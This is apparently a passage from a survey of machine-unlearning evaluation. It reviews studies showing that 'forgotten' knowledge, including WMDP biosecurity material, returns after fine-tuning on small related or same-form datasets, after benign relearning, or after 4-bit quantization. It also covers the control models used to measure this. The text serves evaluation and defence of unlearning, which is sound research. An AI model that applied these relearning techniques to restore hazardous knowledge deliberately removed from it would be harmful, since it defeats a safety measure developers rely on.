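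Deeb and Roger made the unlearning much stronger to check whether the methods had failed only because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge. In one series of runs, they used RMU on the Years facts until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%. This left the model of little use for anything, but retraining still brought back most of the dates. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released with the WMDP benchmark, so that the result would not depend on their own use of the method, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy.

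Another objection is that practice on T might reverse only crude hiding. If a model learned to hide each fact separately, practice on other facts might not recover it. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the new knowledge had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second.

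The retain set also consisted of random birthdays, so the unlearned model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. After a long search for working settings, its accuracy was 35% on the birthdays it was meant to hide and 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back up to 83%.

So RTT can find knowledge that has been hidden quite selectively, at least in this artificial case. Deeb and Roger expect that it might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on one fact would then uncover only that fact. A low score after RTT is therefore good evidence that the information isn't hidden in the ways they tested, but weaker evidence that it is gone.

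### Knowledge added by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays in its ordinary form, without frozen layers, RMU again had a high recovery rate. But the rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, compared with at least 88% for the same two methods on pretrained facts.

As a check, Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%, a little above guessing, as expected when reporting the best of many runs. The low recovery rates are close to this level if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Two fairly simple methods seem to have removed most of the inserted facts, or at least prevented this attack from recovering them.

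Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on facts inserted by fine-tuning, may measure only whether a method can undo a recent, shallow change. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and they leave open how easily methods can remove fine-tuned knowledge in general.

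The result is sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier draft by Deeb and Roger, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and RTT did recover the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found the mistake and replaced the duplicates. RTT could then no longer recover most of the birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answer.

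### Models that never saw the forget set

Evaluators can also separate uncovering from teaching by giving exactly the same retraining to a model that never trained on the forget set. This works even when the retraining data contains the answers. Anything that model gains must be new learning, so if the unlearned model gains much more from the same data in the same number of steps, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

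In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this control on TOFU. They removed 400 questions and answers about 20 authors, a tenth of the dataset, then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a random 40 of the 400. During fine-tuning, they measured extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only the first few words of an answer to complete the rest.

The model trained only on the retained authors kept a low extraction strength throughout, so the 40 examples taught it little. A large rise in an unlearned model would therefore be hard to explain as new learning. Extraction strength rose sharply for RMU with ordinary updates. NPO, which pushes down the probability of the old answers, ended with the lowest extraction strength of the three methods tested.

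Choi and colleagues also tested each method with their own kind of update, which changes the entries of a weight matrix jointly instead of separately. This update reduced recovery for every method, and the NPO version stayed close to the never-trained model throughout, which is about the best result this test can give. But the test covered only inserted knowledge and one small training set, and a longer or different attack might still reveal a difference between the two models.

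Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, ran a harsher version, fine-tuning on the whole forget set. Even the never-trained model could learn the answers from this data, so the test was how much faster the unlearned models improved. Their method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that a classifier cannot trace to the deleted data. DareU's score rose faster than the never-trained model's but more slowly than the scores after gradient ascent, NPO or IDK, which trains a model to reply that it does not know.

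The ranking is less clear than it looks, because Lu and colleagues plot each model's gain from its own starting point, and the starting points were far apart. Their scores on the forget set before relearning, measured by word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L), were as follows:

| Model | Score before relearning |
|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.908 |
| DareU | 0.407 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.381 |
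| NPO | 0.286 |
| IDK | 0.028 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 |

The IDK model could gain 0.35 just by attempting answers again in the usual style, since a model with no knowledge of the authors scores 0.381. Gradient ascent had left its model answering every forget-set question with gibberish, so much of its rapid gain could have come from learning to write sentences again. Comparing it with the never-trained model does not correct for this effect, because that model had no such damage to repair. DareU and the never-trained model started from similar scores, so the gap between their curves is the most informative part of the result, and it suggests that DareU left some knowledge behind.

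Tests on images show why researchers should run the same attack on the control as on the unlearned model. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers retrained without a class got 0% of its images right. After an attack designed to work without the original training data, they got an average of 33% right on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The same scores from an unlearned model would have looked like evidence that it had retained knowledge of the class, but these classifiers had never been trained on it.

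The contrast can also be very large. In one of *UnAct*'s tests, five steps of relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten class to 87.3% for the paper's own method and 33.6% for a rival called SSD, while the retrained model stayed at 0.0%. Neither method had removed the class in a strong sense, and in this test the paper's method had hidden it less securely than SSD.

Another test in the same paper had to be discarded because the attack damaged the retrained model, which served as the control. With only one forgotten image in each training step, the model's accuracy on the classes it should have kept fell to between 4% and 41%. A control this damaged might fail to learn the missing class simply because it can no longer learn anything properly. An evaluator should therefore track the control's general performance during the attack as well as its score on the forget set.

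*UNO* makes the comparison by dividing the unlearned model's gain over 50 updates by the gain of a model retrained without the forgotten class. A ratio above one means the unlearned model recovered more. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, the ratio was above one for every unlearned model, but results differed sharply between datasets. Each figure came from a single attack and 128 generated images per measurement, so small differences between methods may be noise.

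### When facts are not independent

The two controls fail in different circumstances. RTT needs a set of facts that give no clues to one another, which is hard to build. To make WMDP suitable, Deeb and Roger removed questions that closely resembled others and questions that tested a skill. The filter kept only 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of those it discarded were suitable.

Facts outside the dataset can also give clues. Juan Carlos became king two days after the dictator Francisco Franco died, in November 1975. A model that had truly forgotten the accession date could still infer it if it retained the date of Franco's death and the link between the two events. If retraining led the model to make that inference, the date would count as hidden knowledge under RTT. Such inferences seem unlikely to explain most of an 88% recovery rate across three datasets, but they could explain some of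 it. Deeb and Roger could rule out this kind of leakage for the birthdays because they had a model that had never seen those birthdays, but they had no such model for pretrained facts.

Comparison with a never-trained model works much better when facts are connected. Someone who reads two of TOFU's answers about an author may be able to guess parts of a third. In Choi and colleagues' test, the never-trained model received the same hints as the unlearned ones, and its extraction strength stayed low. The evaluator does not need to know which facts are connected, because the control's score already includes whatever a model can infer from the training data.

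The never-trained control is hard to get for pretrained knowledge, because it would mean repeating the pretraining without it. Lu and colleagues give the cost of this as one reason for testing only fine-tuned knowledge. As a result, language-model studies mostly use the control on inserted facts, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look unusually robust on such facts. RTT can test pretrained facts, but only if researchers can find enough independent ones.

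Skills are even harder to test. Deeb and Roger give the example of a developer who wants a model to forget how to write code. Any set of programming exercises large enough to reveal a hidden ability would also teach some programming, so there is no obvious way to divide the skill into a T and a V. A never-trained control would have to be a model that had learned everything from the web except code.

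## Can unrelated or harmless training data bring forgotten knowledge back?

The relearning attacks described so far use some of the material that the developer wanted to remove. The developer might keep that material private, but anyone can find ordinary text on the same subject on the web. Hu and colleagues tested whether training on text that doesn't contain the forgotten answers can still bring them back. They call this benign relearning. In some of their experiments the attacker has only public text on the subject, and in others the attacker has a lopsided sample of the forget set with the answers left out.

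The TOFU test used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn ten invented authors. The researchers picked one book by each author and set aside every question and answer that mentioned its title. The attacker then trained the model on a sample of the remaining questions and answers, and succeeded if the model produced the missing title.

For the Harry Potter test, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on text from the novels, trivia and fan discussions, then unlearned that material with Eldan and Russinovich's method. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the attacker's data, which left passages about her friends. When asked, for example, which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After training on those passages, it answered "Hermione Granger".

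In both tests, the attack recovered the missing titles or name more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, success fell once the attack went past 40 steps, for every length of unlearning tested, so an evaluator who tested only the final model could have missed some of the recovery.

For the WMDP part of their experiments with public text, Hu and colleagues took 15 of the benchmark's questions, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They tested the models on 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92.

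| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After benign relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1.0 | 5.08 |

The models in the table were unlearned using LoRA adapters. When gradient ascent updated all the weights instead, it lowered the score to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2.

These scores rate the whole reply, so part of the gain probably comes from the model writing proper sentences again. Results also depended on the test for RMU, the method that scrambles activations. Relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material.

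Memorised prose is a better test in this respect, because a fluent model is unlikely to produce a novelist's exact words by chance. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 chat model to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT wrote and which contained no text from the excerpt. They then gave the model the first half of 15 passages, each 80 words long, and had it continue them. Its continuations overlapped with the novel's text much more than before this fine-tuning, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO, and some matched the novel word for word.

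### An experiment with paired names

Hu and colleagues suspect that the answers return because unlearning leaves the links between words in place. The usual forget loss is an average over the tokens in a text:

$$\text{forget loss} = \frac{\ell(x_2) + \ell(x_3) + \dots + \ell(x_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of a text from the forget set, and lowering each term makes one token less probable given the tokens before it. Suppose the text contains a word A followed by a word B. Unlearning can stop the model from generating A, and then B will not appear either, even if the model would still generate B after A.

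To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorise long lists of common English first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They then unlearned lists of male names until the model never produced the pair. Next, they cut off each forgotten list at "Anthony" and retrained the model on these shortened lists, so the relearning data contained no example of "Mark" following "Anthony". Finally, they gave the model 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

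| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Recovery rose steeply with how often the two names had appeared together in the model's original training data. The prediction loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although the relearning data did not train the model to predict "Mark" there. This fits the explanation well, but the set-up favours the attacker because the relearning data is the exact opening of the forgotten text.

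They then repeated the attack with other kinds of text:

| Relearning text | Recovery of the pair |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the text is more closely related to the forget set. But the Japanese text did no better than gibberish, even though it contained the name that should lead to "Mark". The female names did better than either, but a list of female names resembles a list of male names in both form and subject, so the experiment cannot show which resemblance mattered.

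### Does a closer topic restore more?

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, treated topic as the important variable and built a benchmark called BLUR around it. BLUR has three grades of relearning text for each subject, ordered by how closely they relate to it. For Harry Potter, the closest grade describes the characters, the middle one covers wizards and magic in general, and the last is Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. For WMDP, the closest grade is the background text from the earlier study and the middle one is college biology. For RWKU, which covers famous people, the closest grade is text about loosely related films and celebrities, and the middle one is text about car brands.

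The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the original model's answer reappears. SCRUB is an unlearning method that trains a model to diverge from the original model on the forget set and match it on other data.

| Benchmark | Method | Unlearned | Closest topic | Middle topic | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
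| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

On Harry Potter and WMDP, training on text closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it under every unlearning method. The pattern was less consistent on RWKU. Text about cars led to slightly higher scores than text about celebrities after NPO. Lorem Ipsum lowered the scores of all three models.

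Some of the WMDP gains probably come from the model regaining fluency. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a given model, and a low value usually indicates ordinary prose. Measured with the original model, the perplexity of WMDP answers was 1.5 for the original model's own answers and 229 for the gradient-ascent model's. Almost any training on normal text could help a model that damaged produce answers that share a few more words with a proper one.

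On Harry Potter, the gradient-ascent model still wrote normally, with a perplexity of 1.8, so the rise from 0.29 to 0.49 needs another explanation. One possibility is that the training text contained some of the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reprints the closest-topic passages with ten sample test questions. The passages answer two of them, which ask for Harry Potter's birthday and what Dumbledore left Ron in his will, although BLUR's designers had meant to exclude such answers. Two questions in ten could not account for the whole rise, but they gave the closest topic an advantage unrelated to uncovering forgotten knowledge.

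### Equal steps and the best step

Yoon and colleagues object more generally that BLUR measures recovery after one epoch, which gives the model more updates when the training set is larger. The three grades of text differ in size, so an apparent effect of topic may come from the amount of training.

The comparison also depends on when the model is tested. On WMDP, one epoch on the closest set and one on the middle set gave the model the same number of updates, but its score rose and fell during training. After two steps, the score was higher with the college biology text than with the text on the forgotten subject.

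Yoon and colleagues therefore trained on every set for the same number of steps (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU), tested the model after each step, and kept the best score. Keeping the best score suits a security test, because an attacker can stop training whenever the results are best. The best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, but each set's best score came from the same number of tests.

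Under this protocol, the closest topic lost most of its advantage. The middle set often did nearly as well, and on Harry Potter even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two.

### Sentence form

Yoon and colleagues argue that what matters most is whether the training text has the same form as the forgotten text. They measure this with the Levenshtein distance, $d_{\text{Lev}}$, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

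$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The vertical bars stand for the length of a string. The measure compares characters and does not take meaning into account. For example, changing five of the 25 characters in "What is Harry's birthday?" gives "What is Frodo's birthday?", so the similarity is 0.80. "When was Harry born?" has the same answer as the first question but is twelve edits away from it, so the similarity is only 0.52.

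Their main experiment uses TOFU to compare relearning data that shares the test questions' topic with data that shares their form. They had a Llama-2 model unlearn ten authors, then tested it with questions asking for those authors' full names. A typical question began "What is the full name of the author born in", followed by a city and a date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other used similarly worded questions to ask for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember. The average similarity to the test questions and answers was 0.2349 for the same-topic set and 0.4513 for the same-form set.

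The same-form set restored more names than the same-topic set under gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. In one set of runs, it restored 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23, while the same-topic set had restored none after 47. With only ten forgotten authors, each name changes the rate by about ten percentage points, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had not been trained on the forgotten authors, and it produced no names with either set, so the names must have come from information the unlearned model retained. Training on the same-topic set did not help the unlearned model name an author born in Kuwait City, even though the set contained the missing names and one of its answers states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born there.

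They trace the effect to the wording of the answers, most of which begin with some version of "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent penalises every token in an answer, including the ones that many answers share. During unlearning, the loss on these stock phrases grew faster than the loss on the names, so the model was mainly losing the ability to start the sentence.

A test by Yoon and colleagues supports this. They gave the unlearned model the question and the beginning of the answer, up to the word "is", and the model supplied the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on questions about other authors would work in much the same way, by teaching the model to start the sentence again. The name would then follow, as "Mark" followed "Anthony" in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

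Yoon and colleagues also looked beyond TOFU, where the questions are unusually uniform, by trying ten questions about Harry Potter on a Llama-2 model that knew the novels from pretraining. BLUR's closest-topic passages contained at least partial answers to five of the ten but had little effect. Questions in the same form about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and other characters had a strong effect. However, the scores came from a GPT-4o judge rating the quality of each answer, and some were higher than the original model's. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain that, so practice at answering trivia questions must have helped too.

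In another test, they trained a model on sentences copied from a forgotten scientific article, with the key terms replaced by nonsense. This restored almost everything within about 24 steps and worked better than training on questions worded like the test questions. However, the altered sentences kept some of the original terms, so they were still partly related to the topic.

Some evidence also suggests that form is not the whole explanation. The similarity scores of BLUR's three Harry Potter sets are 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, and the other BLUR sets range from 0.18 to 0.23. These differences are too small to explain much about why one set works better than another. Deeb and Roger's attack used a different format from their forget set, yet it recovered most of the pretrained knowledge. Matching the form of the forget set seems to be a very effective way to revive the forgotten knowledge, at least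 when that form is rigid, but not the only way.

This creates a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They could screen out training data about a person whose records they have deleted, but it would be much harder to catch harmless questions about other people that are worded like the deleted ones.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses stock phrases, varying the phrasing should make it suppress the names. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test question in the forget set in a different style. The question about the author from Kuwait City became a statement that someone born there on that date had grown up to be a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. Rewriting reduced the similarity between the forget-set questions and the same-form relearning questions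 from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, same-form relearning brought back no names. The success rate of supplying the start of the answer fell to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning and to zero after that. Rewrites by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, gave almost the same protection.

Unlearning with the rewritten set also did less damage to the rest of the model, probably because it needed fewer steps. The average utility score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original wording. On real authors it was 0.49 compared with 0.40, and on general facts it hardly differed. Both models lost a lot of what they should have kept, but the one that resisted relearning was less damaged, so damage alone doesn't explain its resistance.

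In these tests, the relearning questions kept their standard wording, which the new forget set no longer resembled. A fairly obvious response from an adaptive attacker would be to paraphrase the questions too, and train on name questions in many styles.

### How unrelated is unrelated text?

The text in these experiments was mostly related to the forget set by subject or wording. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, report that ten unrelated examples are enough to bring forgotten knowledge back. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. One was the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, one used NPO, and one used direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that here taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B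 scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

| Method | Before the attack | After fine-tuning on ten examples | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell by less than two percentage points. With a thousand examples, all three models recovered completely.

Ten short documents could hardly have taught the models the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. That would be true even if the documents were closely related to the questions, but the claim that unrelated data can revive the knowledge depends on how unrelated they were. The ten documents came from WMDP's own retain set, which consists of general biology papers chosen to exclude the hazardous topics. The retain set does not overlap with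 the forget set, but it belongs to the same broad field.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, seem at first to contradict this result. They studied methods related to RMU that unlearn by adding a chosen direction to the model's activations on forget-set text, or by removing one. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples of three kinds of text. A few examples from the forget set restored the knowledge, as did a few that they call "forget-relevant", but "forget-irrelevant" examples did not.

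Most of the conflict between the two studies arises because they label the same text differently. Dang and colleagues use the WMDP retain set as their relevant text, but Łucki and colleagues call it unrelated. Dang and colleagues' irrelevant text is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on WikiText, but their figures for ten examples come from the retain set. Both studies therefore show that a little general biology can undo unlearning in this family of methods.

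Dang and colleagues made models unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material together. In one model, training on five of the forgotten cybersecurity documents raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the original 63.9%. Learning about cybersecurity doesn't teach biology, so subject matter doesn't fully explain this recovery either. However, unlearning had disrupted the model's activations on both subjects.

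Dang and colleagues had used WikiText as the retain set, so unlearning had kept the model's activations on that kind of text close to the original, and further training on Wikipedia articles would have little to repair. General biology papers were not in the retain set, and they resemble the forget set enough that the disruption probably spread to them. If this explanation is right, whether a training example restores forgotten knowledge depends mainly on whether unlearning changed how the model processes that example. That would also fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that training on questions of the same form pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten ones. Neither study tested the explanation directly. Fan and colleagues' runs on tasks such as school mathematics provide a further check on the effect of data from outside the subject.

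The result also depends on the unlearning method. Unlearning in the cybersecurity example used a random direction. When Dang and colleagues instead used a direction associated with truthful answers, training on five forgotten biology documents left accuracy at about the level of guessing. But an attack on the same model's activations brought accuracy back to 62.8%, so the failure of that training to restore the knowledge did not mean it was gone.

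### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers of image generators face the same problem when they try to remove a celebrity's face, a copyrighted character or a type of object. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for whether a concept stays suppressed after later fine-tuning, and notes that this has received little attention in existing methods.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (*Unstable Unlearning*, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, as a user might do to improve its portraits. They used a face-recognition program to measure how often the model drew the erased people. In another task they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned the model on other objects. The table gives the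 percentage of images that showed the erased person or object.

| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
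| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this "concept resurgence". The celebrity results are unusually clear evidence that fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge, because photographs of other actors don't show what a particular actor looks like. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning images as unrelated, but they were still of celebrities, much as Łucki and colleagues' unrelated documents were still about biology. They also prove that, in a simplified linear model, any overlap between the fine-tuning updates and what the model was supposed to forget causes some resurgence.

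Resurgence was weaker for a single fictional character, Iron Man. After fine-tuning, he appeared in 36.7% of images from the model unlearned with EraseDiff, 10% with ESD and none with UCE.

UCE and MACE, which held up best, both calculate their main edit directly rather than through gradual training. They change the cross-attention weights, which connect the words of the prompt to the image. The location of the edit also mattered in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which compares two versions of ESD. One version changes weights outside cross-attention, which are the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates. With this version, an erased golf ball came back after training on only 50 images. The version that changes only cross-attention was about four times as robust. Artistic styles needed far more data than objects to return, perhaps because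 the network spreads a style over more of its weights. UCE did badly in this comparison because golf balls still appeared in 80% of its images before any attack.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found a fault that the table doesn't show. After fine-tuning, a model could draw an erased object when a user asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane. This happened with UCE, as well as ESD, MACE and SDD, in at least one of the object tasks.

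## Can forgotten knowledge return without further training?

People who compress a model to fit on a laptop usually do it by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. A model with seven billion weights then takes up about 7 or 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. Someone who fine-tunes an unlearned model knows that they are changing it, but someone who quantizes one usually expects the same model, only slightly less accurate, and may not even know that it went through unlearning.

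With four bits, a weight can take at most sixteen values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the values evenly, with a step Δ that depends on the largest weight in the group, and moves every weight to the nearest one:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.7. With four bits the step is 0.7/7, or 0.1. A weight that was 0.312 before unlearning and 0.318 afterwards becomes 0.3 in both cases, so rounding erases the change. With eight bits the step is 0.7/127, or about 0.0055, and the two values round to different numbers, about 0.314 and 0.320.

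Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that this happens to most of the weights in an unlearned model. Their formula divides by $2^{N-1}$, which makes the steps slightly smaller but doesn't affect the example. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning to preserve the model's usefulness. For example, the MUSE benchmark uses a peak rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in Llama 3 8B's original training. The original and unlearned models therefore have very similar weights, and rounding makes them even more similar. Since the quantized original keeps most of its knowledge, the quantized unlearned model should have it too.

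Rounding enlarges some small changes instead of erasing them. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.348 to 0.352 crosses a rounding boundary, so its rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.006 has a 6% chance of crossing a boundary. So 4-bit rounding turns many small, coordinated changes into a few large jumps, which may be one reason why recovery is often incomplete.

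### What came back at four bits

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE. They ran each method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. The forget set was BBC articles in one part of the benchmark and the Harry Potter novels in the other. Neither base model had seen its forget set in pretraining, so training each one on only its retain set produces a comparison model that has never seen the forget set.

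The table gives verbatim scores for the novels. To get each score, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
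| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding the weights to eight bits made almost no difference. At four bits, three of the unlearned models could again reproduce much of the novels. Rounding did not raise the score of the comparison model, which had never trained on the novels, so the text must have survived in the unlearned models' weights. At four bits, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the drift penalty scored 75.6, compared with 13.6 for the comparison model and 85.3 for the original, so it recovered 86% of the difference between those two. Zhang and colleagues calculate that models unlearned with some protection for the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at four bits.

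Gradient ascent with retain training seems to have withstood quantization, but the model's score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the quantized original's 36.8. These questions are a weaker test than verbatim text, because the quantized comparison model scored 24.1 without having trained on the novels.

Some models also got better at what they were supposed to keep. On the news articles, the same method's retain-set score rose from 34.2 to 47.7 after 4-bit rounding. Coarser weights normally make a model less capable, so rounding most likely removed part of the unlearning along with its side effects. Gradient ascent alone had damaged its model so badly that it scored zero on everything, at every precision.

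Two other rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to keep the rounding error small, and they gave nearly the same results as plain rounding on the news articles. The effect also appeared on RWKU, which tests facts from pretraining rather than inserted text. There, 4-bit rounding raised the question-answering score from 27.6 to 49.3 for a model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 25.7 to 47.3 for one trained to reply that it did not know. The original model scored 76.4.

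Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer weights. It finds the modules (parts of a layer, such as an attention head) to which the forget loss is most sensitive, and trains only those, at ten times the usual learning rate. On the novels, SURE kept the 4-bit verbatim scores of all four protected methods at 16.4 or below, near the comparison model's 13.6. It worked less well on knowledge, as NPO with the drift penalty scored 36.9 on questions about the novels at four bits, slightly higher than without SURE.

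Adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain training also lowered the score on a general trivia test from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings. When they raised the learning rate without selecting modules, three of the four models lost nearly all their knowledge of the retain set. A later method, *QUAIL* (2026), instead adds a loss term that requires a minimum gap between the unlearned model's output scores and the outputs it should move away from. It substantially reduced recovery at four bits while keeping competitive utility.

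### Where rounding restored little or nothing

Fan and colleagues found that the effect of quantization depends on the benchmark. They quantized models unlearned with NPO and RMU and tested them on the Harry Potter part of MUSE and on WMDP's biosecurity questions. MUSE scores measure overlap with the reference answers, out of 100, and WMDP scores are multiple-choice accuracy. Utility means the retain-set score for MUSE and MMLU accuracy for WMDP.

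| Benchmark | Method | Forget score, full | Forget score, 4 bits | Utility, full | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books | NPO | 2.10 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 48.79 |
| MUSE Books | RMU | 24.44 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 25.84 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WMDP | RMU | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first row agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, but on WMDP rounding restored nothing. Fan and colleagues got a similar WMDP result with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. They conclude that removing particular texts is less stable under quantization than removing hazardous knowledge. However, the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including where the knowledge came from and what form the answers take. The origin of the knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because facts from pretraining did return on RWKU.

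A model may still retain knowledge even if rounding its weights doesn't raise its score. The RMU model still scored at the level of guessing after rounding, but in Łucki and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning another RMU model on ten general biology papers restored most of what it had lost.

An evaluator has to rule out a general loss of ability before treating a lower forget score as better forgetting. In the RMU result on MUSE, the forget score fell from 24.44 to 8.16, but the retain-set score also fell by more than half, because the model had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

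Rounding can also raise the retain-set score. When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to the same benchmark, unlearning reduced this score to zero, and 4-bit rounding then raised it to 41.8. The forget-set question score also rose, from zero to 29.3, but part of that rise must come from the model regaining its general ability to answer questions. The verbatim score, which rose from 14.2 to 50.5, is better evidence of recovered text, because fluent writing alone would not reproduce a novelist's sentences. Zhang and colleagues also quantized the original model and one never trained on the forget set, which shows how much of a change comes from rounding itself.

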